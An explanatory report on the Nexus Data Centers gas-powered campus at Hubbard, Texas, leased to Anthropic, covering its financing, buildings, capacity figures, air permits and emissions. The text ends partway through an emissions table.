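# The Nexus Data Centers campus in Hubbard, Texas, and its place in Anthropic's computing supply

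## The project, the companies and the March 2026 report

Nexus Data Centers, a developer from The Woodlands, Texas, is building a data center campus at Hubbard, a small city in Hill County about 70 miles south of Dallas. The campus will house computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Its main tenant will be Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude AI models, which uses data centers to train new models and run existing ones for its customers. Nexus intends to power the computers from a gas-fired plant on the site. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, meaning electricity that a customer makes and uses on its own land without sending it through the public grid.

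### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times linked the project to Anthropic and Google on 27 March 2026. According to *Google Backs $5B Texas Data Center for Anthropic, Deepening AI Infrastructure Push* (The Energy Mag, 2026), the newspaper reported that the site covered roughly 2,800 acres, was leased to Anthropic and was already under construction with early loans from the asset manager Eagle Point. The campus would deliver about 500 megawatts (MW) by late 2026 and might eventually grow to 7.7 gigawatts (GW). The first phase could cost more than $5 billion. Google was preparing to provide construction financing, and a group of banks was competing to arrange further debt by the middle of the year. According to the FT's subheading, reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Google nears a deal to help finance Nexus Data Centers' Texas campus*, the location was chosen because direct gas supplies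 could let Nexus avoid the delays of a grid connection.

The FT attributed the financing plans to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither Google nor Anthropic commented on them publicly. An Eagle Point press release from the same month supported part of the story. Eagle Point said it had made the second of two loans to Nexus Apex Holdings, a Nexus company, for a campus of about 2,900 acres with its own power generation. It did not name a tenant or mention Google, and described the site as being for "NeoCloud" and large-scale computing customers in general. A neocloud is a smaller cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips.

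The state's building records also don't identify the tenant. Nexus registered a data center building at Hubbard with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, and the tenant field reads "Not Assigned". The evidence for Anthropic's role in the project therefore comes mostly from journalists' unnamed sources, though there are now several sets of them. CNBC and Reuters described Anthropic as the tenant in July, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan*. Bloomberg did so in August, citing one person, according to The Next Web's *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (2026). Nexus declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic had not replied. The tenancy is hard to doubt because four newsrooms have agreed on it over five months, even if some of them spoke to the same people.

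Other details have changed since the March report. The first phase now has a financing package of about $16 billion, roughly three times the minimum the FT reported, and Google's role in it is to guarantee payments. The 7.7 GW figure is by far the least certain in the report, because it is more than fifteen times the capacity due in 2026 and the financing Nexus completed in August covers only the first phase.

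### The companies

Hubbard is Nexus Data Centers' first campus, and the company has yet to finish one. *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners*, the company's announcement of new investment, described the founders as infrastructure veterans who had together built more than $155 billion worth of projects on undeveloped land. In the Eagle Point release of March 2026, the figure was $180 billion. Both figures are the company's own counts of what its people built in earlier jobs. Ivan Van der Walt is the chief executive. The company works through subsidiaries, so its name varies from document to document. Nexus Apex Holdings borrowed from Eagle Point, and Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC owns the building in the state register. "Apex" is the company's name for the Hubbard project.

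Transition Equity Partners, a private equity firm that specializes in energy infrastructure, bought a share of Nexus. The firm was founded in 2020 and has offices in Chicago, New York and Abu Dhabi. Nexus called the investment "large" but disclosed neither the amount nor the size of the share. Nexus was to use the money to secure critical equipment. Power machinery is scarce in this business, and one of Eagle Point's managers cited Nexus's "control of scarce gas engines" as a reason for lending to it.

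Eagle Point Credit Management, of Greenwich, Connecticut, is a private credit firm, which lends investors' money directly to companies in competition with banks. Thomas Majewski founded it in 2012 with Stone Point Capital. It manages about $14 billion, a modest amount compared with the Wall Street firms that dominate lending of this size. Eagle Point began work on a Nexus loan around September 2025, according to The Next Web, and initially considered lending about $150 million secured on the Hubbard land. By March 2026 it had made two loans of at least $100 million each, and by August it was the largest investor in a further loan of about $1.3 billion.

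Anthropic is a far bigger business than Nexus, the campus's developer, but a young one. It took in about $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. In October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. Nexus and its lenders have more reason to care that Anthropic will owe rent for many years and has only a short record of earning the money to pay it.

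Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, rents computing to Anthropic, supplies it with chips and owns some of its shares. At Hubbard, Google has also agreed to guarantee Anthropic's payments, so it will pay if Anthropic does not. Google has an investment-grade credit rating, meaning lenders consider it unlikely to default, and its guarantee makes them willing to lend to Nexus on better terms.

### Why the industry counts in megawatts

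Electricity is a better measure of how much computing a building can do than floor area, because each generation of AI chips does more work and produces more heat in the same space. A chip turns nearly all the power it draws into heat, so its power draw determines both how much electricity the site must supply and how much heat the cooling system must remove. If one AI chip, with its share of the surrounding server and network, uses 1.5 kilowatts, 500 MW would run about 330,000 chips. The true number depends on the chip, so this is only a rough indication of the campus's scale.

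That sum counts only the IT load, which is the power the computers use. A data center also uses electricity for fans, pumps and chillers, and loses some in transformers and backup batteries. Engineers express this overhead as the ratio of total power to IT load, called power usage effectiveness. With a ratio of 1.2, an IT load of 500 MW means a total demand of 600 MW. A site that makes all its own electricity needs more generating capacity than that, because some generators will always be down for repair and it can't draw on the grid to replace them.

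One campus can therefore have several correct "sizes". *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) lists about 1 GW of IT capacity, 525 MW of approved grid supply and a proposed 933 MW gas plant for Google's Goodnight campus in the Texas Panhandle. The published figures for Hubbard also differ. Oladimeji (2026), writing for the data center directory Baxtel, notes that trade coverage in December 2025 described a 600 MW project. The FT gave a figure of 500 MW three months later, and by July reporters were writing about a 1.6 GW power plant. The two smaller figures could describe the same plan, measured once at the generators and once at the computers, or the plan could have changed. The Energy Mag calls the 500 MW "capacity", which fits either explanation.

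### Who does what

A developer such as Nexus finds land within reach of fuel, water and fiber-optic lines, obtains the permits, orders the generators and puts up the buildings. It rarely has enough cash for this, so it borrows against the rent that a tenant has promised. The tenant therefore usually signs before the buildings exist. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the arrangement to a mall developer using a store chain's 20-year lease to get a construction loan before the mall is built.

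The tenant pays the rent, decides what the computers will do and arranges for the chips. The chips usually cost more than the building and are bought or leased from a separate supplier. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Google's are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025) describes as custom designed to speed up machine learning. Someone must also run the data halls day to day. At other sites, Anthropic has hired a specialist, Fluidstack, for development and operations.

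### Why lease a building at all

Anthropic could buy all its computing from cloud providers, and still buys much of it from them. When it buys from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, those companies own the data centers and the chips, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and Anthropic pays for computing capacity. The cloud provider finds the land, waits for the power and bears the risk that the chips will lose value quickly. In return, Anthropic pays a price that includes the provider's profit, and it competes with the provider's other customers for the same machines.

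In the S-1, Anthropic describes a newer approach called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that others operate for it. Global Data Center Hub quotes its stated strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are chips built for AI work). The chips can't be used until the land, power and buildings are in place, and Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its computing needs before. If it commits to the building now, it can choose the chips when the building is nearly ready, by which time better ones may be on sale.

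Leasing also lets Anthropic use sites designed for its needs and spend very little cash at the start. When Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion program of data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, it stressed that the sites were custom built to run its own workloads efficiently. Other companies borrow to build the sites, and Anthropic starts paying when the leases begin. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, although by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had yet to begin.

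The drawback is a very long obligation. Some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements run for 20 years, with rents that rise annually and fuel costs that pass to Anthropic without a cap. Its leases on equipment from the chip company Broadcom last five years, so a building like those at Hubbard could outlast several generations of the machines inside it. Kahn worries about the mismatch between these long commitments and Anthropic's customers, who can mostly cut their usage or leave at short notice. Cloud contracts do not remove that problem, since Anthropic owes much of its promised cloud spending whether or not it uses the capacity, but someone else is responsible for the building when the contract ends.

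Hubbard is part of a wider move in this direction. In June 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic planned to lease and manage its own data centers and wanted Google to back the lease payments. The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026), a Reuters summary, said the plan involved more than a dozen preliminary agreements in the United States, with a combined capacity above 1 GW. The October filing made the intention official. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, concluded from it that the company intends to set up its own data centers.

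### Chronology

- 2025: Nexus begins construction at Hubbard and announces the investment from Transition Equity Partners.
- Around September 2025: Eagle Point starts work on its first loan to Nexus.
- December 2025: Trade coverage describes a 600 MW gas-powered data center project at Hubbard.
- January 2026: Scheduled start of work on a $400 million data center building, according to Oladimeji.
- March 2026: Eagle Point announces the second of its two loans to Nexus Apex Holdings.
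- 27 March 2026: The Financial Times reports Anthropic's lease and Google's plan to help finance the campus.
- 4 June 2026: Hill County drops its moratorium on data centers after a lawsuit and adopts a checklist for developers, as Goldenstein (2026) reports in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*.
- 11 June 2026: The Information reports Anthropic's plan to lease and manage its own data centers.
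- 30 July 2026: CNBC reports that Nexus is in advanced talks to borrow $15 billion, with Google backing Anthropic's obligations.
- August 2026: News emerges that the $1.3 billion loan has closed and that Nexus has made its final investment decision, the point at which a developer has its funding in place and commits to build.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files its S-1.
- November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading, by the account of Faisal (2026), in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*.

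## The land, the buildings and the construction schedule

### The site and its acreage

The campus is on rural land just outside Hubbard, between Highway 171 and County Road 3369, according to the Lakelander, a Hill County newspaper. Nexus gave the state an address on another county road, 357 HCR 3372, while *Nexus Hubbard Campus*, an entry in the online directory Data Center Map, lists 880 State Highway 171. Both addresses could be right, because the site covers several square miles and probably borders more than one road.

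Published figures for the campus's area range from 742 acres to about 2,900. The lowest is the lot size in Baxtel's *Nexus*, a directory page for the first building, so it probably describes a single parcel. In February 2026, when Hill County's commissioners were considering the project, the Lakelander put the whole campus at about 2,000 acres. A month later the FT reported 2,800 acres and Eagle Point about 2,900. Those two figures probably describe the same land, rounded differently, since they appeared within weeks of each other and the FT knew of Eagle Point's loans.

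Nexus may have bought the additional 900 acres over the winter, or it may have presented only part of its holding to the county. Baxtel's page suggests the second. It reports that Nexus holds land north of the Hubbard campus for another campus, called Bastion, 1.31 miles from the first building. A square of 2,900 acres would be a little over two miles on each side, so Bastion could easily fall within that area. If so, 2,000 acres is the better figure for the campus that Anthropic is moving into, and the larger figures cover two projects. This is an inference. Baxtel gives no acreage for Bastion, and Eagle Point described its 2,900 acres in March as one campus.

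The buildings need little of this land. Each of the two that Nexus has registered with the state has 491,378 square feet of floor, which would cover about 11 acres if all on one level. Four buildings of that size would cover 45 acres, or 6% of even the 742-acre lot. The power plant, roads and ponds need space too, but a developer probably wouldn't assemble 2,000 acres for four buildings unless it hoped to add more.

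Another Texas project has almost the same acreage and is easy to confuse with Hubbard. Axios' *Anthropic considers Texas data center expansion* (2026) describes talks for Anthropic to occupy a planned 2,842-acre campus near Cedar Creek, in Bastrop County. That site has no known connection with Nexus, and Bastrop County is unrelated to Bastion, the land next to the Hubbard campus.

### The two registered buildings

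Nexus has registered two data center buildings at Hubbard, HB1 and HB2, with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The department keeps the register to check that new buildings are accessible to people with disabilities. The owner supplies the costs and dates, and the state has little reason to audit them. The table combines the department's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for HB1 with its page for HB2.

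| | HB1 | HB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration date | 11 June 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
| Floor area | 491,378 square feet | 491,378 square feet |
| Estimated cost | $400 million | $400 million |
| Start of work | 6 January 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Completion | 29 October 2027 | 5 January 2028 |
| Time from start to completion | nearly 22 months | about 18 months |
| Design firm | HDR Engineering | not assigned |

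Nexus filed the HB1 form five months after the start date on it, so it had seen how the first months of work had gone when it forecast completion in October 2027. That forecast is therefore a better guide than anything Nexus or its lenders said before construction of the building began. The HB2 form is more speculative, because Nexus filed it five days before the planned start and had not yet named a design firm.

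HB2's construction schedule is about three and a half months shorter than HB1's. The forms don't give a reason, but the buildings have identical floor areas, which suggests that Nexus means to repeat the first design. If so, the second building could go faster because the drawings would already exist and the crews would have done the work once.

Nexus's schedule is neither unusually fast nor unusually slow compared with those of other data centers in the same register. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Llano Building 1, in the Texas Panhandle, lists a 12-month schedule for a data center of 484,954 square feet, almost the same size as HB1. The department lists 22 months for a 280,000-square-foot building at Haskell. These schedules are also owners' forecasts. If HB1 could match the Llano schedule, it would be ready in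 January 2027, but in June 2026 Nexus still expected it to take until October 2027.

### Progress on the ground

Work on the land began before work on the buildings. Nexus Data Centers said in its December 2025 investment announcement, *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners to Advance Buildout*, that construction had begun "earlier this year", and the Lakelander dated site preparation to November 2025. Both accounts are compatible with HB1's official start in January 2026, because builders normally clear and level a site before starting on foundations.

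There is little independent evidence of progress since then. The best comes from Tasha Stevens, a writer for the Central Texas radio station B106, who passes the site on her way home along Highway 31. In *Data Center Construction Boom Breathes New Life Into Local Eateries* (5 June 2026), she described seeing construction crews at work every day. A pizzeria less than two miles away had created four new jobs to serve them. Her account confirms that a sizable workforce was on the site by early summer, but it doesn't show how far construction of the buildings had progressed.

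The state forms name no construction contractor whose announcements might fill the gap. In August, after Nexus had completed its financing for the first phase, *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus’ hyperscale campus* (2026), in the trade publication w.media, gave the same months for both buildings as the state register. It probably took them from the register, so it doesn't independently confirm them. On that schedule, the halfway point of HB1's construction falls in early December 2026.

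### The third and fourth buildings

Nexus has told the county that it plans four data center buildings, which the Lakelander reported would be 400,000 square feet each. The two that Nexus has registered are 23% larger. If the other two match them, the campus will have almost 2 million square feet of data center space instead of the originally planned 1.6 million.

HB3 and HB4 had not appeared in the state register by September 2026. Zabalist's *Hubbard, TX Construction Projects*, a website that collects the state's filings, listed seven projects in the city, worth $802.8 million in total. HB1 and HB2 account for $800 million of that. The other five projects, which include a Sonic restaurant and a discount store, total $2.8 million, too little for another building on the scale of HB1.

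The last two buildings have no official dates because there is no filing for them. Work may already have started, since Nexus registered HB1 five months late. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, lists Building 4 as planned, with the same floor area as HB1 and an expected opening in 2029. It gives no source for the year, but 2029 is plausible because two more buildings started in late 2026 or 2027 on an 18-month schedule would open in 2028 or 2029.

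Anthropic has signed four data center leases at Hubbard, according to the Reuters account in Dunya News' *Google backs $15bn Texas AI data centre project for Anthropic* (2026). Presumably each lease covers one building. If so, Anthropic has committed to two buildings that Nexus had not yet registered in September, and the first phase, which the lenders are financing, consists of all four buildings.

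### Why a $400 million building belongs to a $16 billion project

Four buildings at $400 million each would cost $1.6 billion. The financing package for the first phase is about ten times that. Both figures can be correct, because the state's form covers one building project, while the lenders are financing a campus with its own power station.

The gas plant is probably the largest other cost. The campus also needs roads, drainage, fiber-optic connections, and substations and cables to carry electricity to the data halls. Nexus must also pay interest for a year or more before the first completed building can earn its full rent, and a prudent lender would require a reserve for delays and overruns. These costs are usual for such a project, and the $16 billion presumably covers most of them, but press accounts of the loans do not break the sum down.

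The $400 million may not be the full cost of one building. Nexus described HB1 only as a data center with site improvements and did not specify whether the estimate includes the cooling plant and electrical equipment. At Hutto, near Austin, the owner of a data center registered the work on one building in separate filings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, so each filing gives only part of the building's cost. One covers offices, a loading dock and the interior walls of 234,820 square feet of data center. Another, with the same floor area, covers the tenant's fit-out, including the overhead conductors that feed power to the computer cabinets and the barriers that keep hot exhaust air away from the cold supply.

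Owners also seem to include different things in their cost estimates. HB1 works out at about $814 per square foot, compared with $602 for Llano Building 1 and $1,250 for the Haskell building. Some of this spread must reflect differences in design, but a twofold gap between large, new data centers in the same state suggests that some estimates include far more equipment than others. The figures for HB1 and HB2 are round and identical, so they also look like early estimates.

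The $400 million presumably excludes whatever Anthropic spends on its own equipment, including chips, because Nexus answered "No" when the state asked whether the tenant was providing the funds. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic plans to install TPUs at Hubbard.

### Whether 500 MW could be ready in 2026

According to the news site Coinlive, the FT reported in March that the first 500 MW was due at the end of 2026. Nexus's filings rule out that date if the figure refers to computers in finished buildings. HB1 should be complete ten months after the end of 2026, and HB2 a year after it.

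Nexus could open HB1 in stages. Developers often hand over one data hall while electricians are still working on the next, and the completion date on a state form may refer to the last hall. Some of HB1's capacity could therefore be ready before that date, but if the 500 MW is spread evenly over four buildings, all of HB1 would supply only 125 MW. To reach 500 MW in 2026, the other three buildings would have to open that year as well. HB2's official start date was 30 June, which would leave six months to build it, and the last two buildings were not yet on the register in September.

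The 500 MW more plausibly referred to the electricity supply. Generators can be ready before the buildings they serve, and Nexus's lenders were stressing power at the time. In Eagle Point's March 2026 release, one of its managers praised Nexus for a "differentiated path to power within the next 12 months", which would mean power by March 2027 at the latest. Someone who knew of that plan could reasonably have told the FT to expect 500 MW around the end of 2026. Readers would then take that as the date when Anthropic could start using the campus, although the buildings were due much later.

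The date may also have been too optimistic, or may have slipped. In March, Nexus had early loans from Eagle Point but not the bank financing for the main construction work, which it secured only in the summer. In May, Cleanview listed a first phase of 500 MW opening in 2026, but its later entry for HB2, on a different page, gives 2028. This change is weak evidence that Nexus revised its plans, because Cleanview may have copied the FT's date and then replaced it with dates from the state register.

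The electricity explanation has the most support, because it is based on a statement one of Nexus's lenders made in the same month as the FT report. The schedule may also have slipped somewhat. Either way, the campus can provide Anthropic with little or no computing in 2026, and the best public estimate for completion of the first building is October 2027. The computers may start running somewhat later if Anthropic still has to install and test them after the handover.

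### What the capacity figures measure

The figures for the campus's power range from 500 MW to 7.7 GW, and they measure different things at different stages of the plan. The table shows the most likely meaning of each figure and the equivalent power per building. The per-building numbers are all inferences, made by dividing each figure equally among four buildings.

| Figure | What it most likely measures | For each of four buildings |
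|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | The first phase, as the FT reported it in March 2026 | 125 MW |
| 600 MW | The campus Nexus proposed in December 2025 | 150 MW |
| 1.6 GW | The generating capacity of the on-site gas plant | 400 MW |
| 7.7 GW | The possible size of the site in the long run | not applicable |

The 600 MW figure is the oldest. Data Center Map still uses it for the campus, along with the early figure of 2,000 acres, and w.media repeated it in August as an upper limit. Neither specifies whether it covers the computers alone or everything on the site, so it may still be the FT's 500 MW with overhead added.

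Reuters and Quartz are clearer about the 1.6 GW, which both describe as the capacity of the gas plant. Cleanview lists HB2 and Building 4 at 400 MW each, and four such buildings would total 1.6 GW. Cleanview may have divided the plant's capacity by four to get its figure. If it did, 400 MW overstates the power available to the computers in one building, because it makes no allowance for overhead or spare generators.

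If a quarter of the 1.6 GW plant were held back for repairs and breakdowns, 1.2 GW would remain. If overhead added a fifth to the computers' demand, that would supply about 1 GW of IT load, or 250 MW in each building. Both allowances are illustrative, and Nexus's could be quite different. But even with generous reserves, the plant is far larger than 500 MW of computers would need.

Nexus therefore seems either to have enlarged the first phase or to be building part of the plant for later phases early. The cost figures make an enlargement more likely. In March the FT put the first phase at more than $5 billion for 500 MW, or more than $10 million per megawatt. The package of about $16 billion for 1.6 GW also works out to about $10 million per megawatt. Cost and capacity have both roughly tripled, as they would if Nexus had enlarged the first phase.

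There are reasons to be cautious about this. The $5 billion was a minimum, and the 500 MW may refer to computers while the 1.6 GW refers to generators. The number of buildings also appears to have stayed at four, with only 23% more floor space than Nexus first described. Tripling the power would mean fitting much more equipment into each building, raising its power from 125 MW to 400 MW, or from about 250 watts per square foot of HB1 to more than 800. Nexus could have redesigned the halls around newer, more power-hungry chips, or kept the original halls and bought generators for buildings it has yet to announce. The public documents don't show which it did.

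### The 7.7 GW ambition

The largest figure for the campus is 7.7 GW, nearly five times the size of the first-phase power plant. The FT reported it as something the site might eventually support. Cleanview lists a planned expansion of 7,200 MW with no opening year, but probably derived that number from the FT's report, since it is exactly 7.7 GW minus the first 500 MW.

Land would not be the main obstacle to reaching 7.7 GW. That capacity would take about 62 buildings the size of HB1 at 125 MW each, and 19 or 20 at 400 MW each. If they were single-story, the 62 buildings would cover roughly 700 acres. Even with space for power plants and roads, they might fit on 2,900 acres, especially if that total includes Bastion. The 7.7 GW figure may be an estimate of how much the site could hold, which a developer can make long before it has customers.

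Money is a much greater obstacle. At the first phase's rate of about $10 million per megawatt, 7.7 GW would cost about $77 billion, of which Nexus has raised about $16 billion. The 1.6 GW gas plant now under construction accounts for about a fifth of the capacity, and the August financing does not pay for the other 6.1 GW. Nexus would also need tenants for that remaining capacity and several more power plants of the same size.

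## The on-site gas power plant

By November 2026, Nexus had a state air permit for about 490 MW of engines, less than a third of the 1.6 GW gas plant for Hubbard's first phase, and was waiting for a second permit for the rest. The missing permit is a more serious problem at Hubbard than it would be at most data centers, because the campus almost certainly has no grid connection to make up the difference.

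### From the pipeline to the chips

Gas reaches a plant like this by pipeline and passes through a meter and valves that regulate its pressure. It then burns in an engine or a turbine. The engines work like very large car engines, with burning gas pushing pistons that turn a shaft. A turbine burns the gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins blades attached to a shaft. In both cases, the shaft drives a generator. Baxtel lists engines, turbines and battery storage for Hubbard.

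The engines probably come from Everllence, a German manufacturer called MAN Energy Solutions until 2025. In July 2026, Everllence (2026) announced an order from an unnamed U.S. customer for an off-grid data center in the United States. According to Modern Power Systems, the order was for 24 engines with a combined output of 480 MW, with deliveries due to start in mid-2026. Nexus's permit is for 24 Everllence engines with a combined output of about 490 MW, so Nexus is very likely the customer. Each engine produces about 20 MW, enough for roughly 13,000 AI chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, not counting the power needed for cooling.

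Hubbard's electrical layout is unlikely to differ much from the usual one for a large campus. In that layout, current flows from the generators through switchgear, a bank of large circuit breakers that can disconnect a faulty machine. Transformers raise the voltage so that the campus cables waste less energy as heat, and a second set beside each building lowers it again. Inside, the current passes through backup batteries to the computer cabinets, where power supplies convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

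### Why developers generate their own power

The main reason for generating power on site is the wait for a grid connection. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs most of the state's grid. By late July 2026, large users had asked ERCOT for 474 GW of connections, about 90% of that for data centers, according to *Around the Grid* (2026), a presentation by the law firm Seyfarth. That is more than five times the grid's record demand of about 85 GW.

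Many of these projects will never be built. Seyfarth warns that the requests can be speculative or duplicate one another, and ERCOT has begun sorting them through a process called Batch Zero, which covers projects of 75 MW or more. About 205 GW had preliminarily qualified by late July. But Batch Zero allocates capacity for 2028 to 2032, so a new applicant could not rely on it for power in 2027, when Nexus expects to complete its first building. In August 2026 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warned in *Texas’ 474GW Data Centre Ramp up in Doubt* that applicants faced "a delay of indeterminate duration".

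Price is a second reason. Wholesale electricity in Texas usually costs tens of dollars per megawatt-hour, but in a shortage it can rise to a legal limit of $5,000. At that price, a 500 MW campus buying on the wholesale market would pay $2.5 million an hour. A campus with its own plant avoids these electricity prices but still has to buy gas, which can also rise sharply in price during the cold weather that makes electricity expensive.

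### What they take on in return

An off-grid developer has to buy its own reserve generators, whereas a grid customer shares the reserves of hundreds of power stations. If each of the 24 Hubbard engines were out of action 5% of the time, for servicing or because of a fault, independently of the others, a campus that needed 20 engines at every moment would run short for about 52 hours a year. If it needed only 18, the shortage would fall to about one hour. On these assumptions, 480 MW of engines can dependably supply about 360 MW, and the other quarter is reserve.

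Operators can schedule servicing for cooler months, when there is more capacity to spare. But a fault in the gas supply or the switchgear could stop many engines at once, and spare engines would not help. Large turbines need bigger reserves. The biggest produce more than 400 MW each, so a 1.6 GW plant with four of them would lose a quarter of its output whenever one stopped. Turbines also lose power in hot weather because the air is thinner, and that is when the cooling system needs the most electricity.

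Unlike most factories, a site that trains AI can have its power use drop and recover within seconds, because thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results. A swing of 100 MW is about a tenth of a percent of peak demand on the Texas grid, but about a fifth of the output of an isolated 480 MW plant. The plant's engines speed up if demand falls faster than they can cut their fuel and slow down if demand jumps, and the frequency of the current rises or falls with their speed. A large enough deviation in frequency trips the safety switches and can black out the site.

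Batteries are the usual remedy, because they can absorb or release power almost instantly while the engines adjust. Some developers also choose machines that adjust quickly. The permit application for the Kilby plant in West Texas described its 15 simple-cycle turbines as critical for meeting customers' "dynamic power demands", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*. A simple-cycle turbine releases its hot exhaust into the air, while a combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas but is slower to start and adjust.

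Developers also turn to engines and simple-cycle turbines because combined-cycle equipment is scarce. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, found that a worldwide backlog was pushing developers toward smaller machines that emit more per unit of electricity, according to Inside Climate News. Engines can also take a long time to arrive. Reed (2026) reports in *Wartsila Gets New 790 MW Data Centre Power Order in Texas* that the Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä took an order in April 2026 for 42 engines for another off-grid data center in Texas, with delivery in 2028. If the Everllence order is for Hubbard, Nexus began receiving its engines about two years earlier than that buyer will. That would explain why Eagle Point considered Nexus's control of engines a reason to lend.

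The plant also needs a constant supply of gas from the pipeline, because a plant of this size can't store much. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, wells and processing plants froze, and some gas-fired power stations had to shut down for lack of fuel. Data Center Map reports that Nexus has applied to install backup diesel generators at Hubbard. They could protect the equipment and keep essential systems running, but replacing 490 MW of gas engines would take roughly 200 typical units of 2 to 3 MW each, and enough diesel to run them.

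### Whether the campus has a grid connection

Published accounts conflict on whether the campus would connect to the grid. AIDIRECTORY's *Nexus proposes 600MW gas-powered data center campus near Hubbard, Texas* (2026), a short summary that credits the FT, reports that the campus would connect to the grid but not use it as its main power source. The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop* is less clear. It says on-site generation would free the campus from "relying entirely on a grid connection", which could imply a partial connection.

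The evidence against a grid connection is stronger. Michael Thomas of Cleanview reports that Nexus told regulators the plant would not be "physically interconnected with any utility". In *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (2026), he concludes that Anthropic can use only what the site generates. Everllence likewise describes its customer's data center as "completely off-grid". A developer's statement to its regulator should count for more than a news summary, especially one that still describes the older 600 MW plan.

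Nexus's statement concerns the power plant, so the site could still have a small separate supply for offices or building work, which would make no difference to Anthropic's computers. Staying fully separate from the grid also has a legal advantage, because a site with no grid link generally falls outside ERCOT's connection studies, according to Seyfarth. Even a site that takes only backup power from the grid has to go through them. Nexus could still apply for a connection later, but it would face the delays it built the plant to avoid.

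### The two air permits

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) decides whether a power plant may pollute the air, and how much. A developer needs the agency's permission through a program called New Source Review before starting construction. A large plant also needs a federal operating permit, called a Title V permit, which gathers its pollution limits in one document.

*Find, Track & Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (2026), a training presentation by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists several kinds of construction permit in order of increasing emissions. A permit by rule covers routine equipment that meets conditions written in advance, and a standard permit does the same for a class of larger equipment, including some gas-fired generators. Neither requires public notice. Next are individual reviews, first for minor sources of pollution and then for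 major ones. These require public notice, and people living within about a mile may be able to get a hearing before a judge.

Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that developers have used the lighter permits for AI power plants. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, the permits covered 10 turbines and 62 backup diesel generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Floodlight that states normally reserve permits by rule for small, common sources such as gas stations.

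According to the Lakelander, Nexus told the county in February 2026 that it had received TCEQ permits for its Hubbard power plant. Baxtel later listed the state air permit as pending. Thomas, whose company checks the TCEQ database daily, found one permit granted and one under review, so each account is correct about part of the plant. The permit types in the table are inferred from the size of the equipment and its emissions.

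| | First permit | Second permit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 24 Everllence gas engines | GE gas turbines |
| Capacity | about 490 MW | up to 5.2 GW |
| Status in mid-November 2026 | issued in June 2025 | pending |
| Probable type | standard permit | major New Source Review |

The engines are typical of projects that receive a standard permit. Inside Climate News reports that many gas projects of up to 500 MW for Texas data centers have received permits within a month. Misae Gas Power, for example, applied on 23 December to install 206 generators with a total capacity of 519 MW and had its permit by 14 January.

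The turbines need much heavier scrutiny. Federal rules generally treat a new plant as a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons for certain types of plant. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Environmental Integrity Project, uses permit documents to put the Hubbard plant's potential annual emissions at 1,550 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, 2,305 tons of carbon monoxide and 1,298 tons of fine particles. The study does not list Hubbard among the plants in or near areas with unhealthy ozone levels, so the plant probably avoids the strictest form of review. Nexus would still have to model the effect on local air and show that it is using the best available pollution controls.

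What Nexus told the county was therefore true of the engines, which would have powered most of the 600 MW campus then under discussion, but not of the 1.6 GW plant that lenders agreed to finance that summer.

Public Citizen uses the term "sham permits" for cases in which a developer obtains a small permit without public notice and then adds equipment that takes the plant over the threshold for major sources. It considers them a breach of the Clean Air Act. The sequence at Hubbard looks similar, but the first permit was not necessarily improper, because the engines could run a smaller campus by themselves and the second application exposes the turbines to a full review. The answer depends partly on what Nexus was planning in June 2025, and the earliest press accounts of a larger plant date from 2026.

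### How much gas the plant would burn

A 500 MW plant running at full output all year makes 4.38 terawatt-hours of electricity (500 MW × 8,760 hours). Its gas use depends on its heat rate, the heat it uses to make one kilowatt-hour. At 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour, which is typical of a large gas engine, it burns 108,000 million Btu a day, or about 106 million cubic feet of gas.

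Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the plant would emit about 2.1 million tonnes a year. The table shows the same calculation with the heat rates Bird and colleagues use for each type of machine.

| Machine | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Gas per day (million Btu) | CO2 per year (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle turbine | 7,614 | 91,000 | 1.8 |
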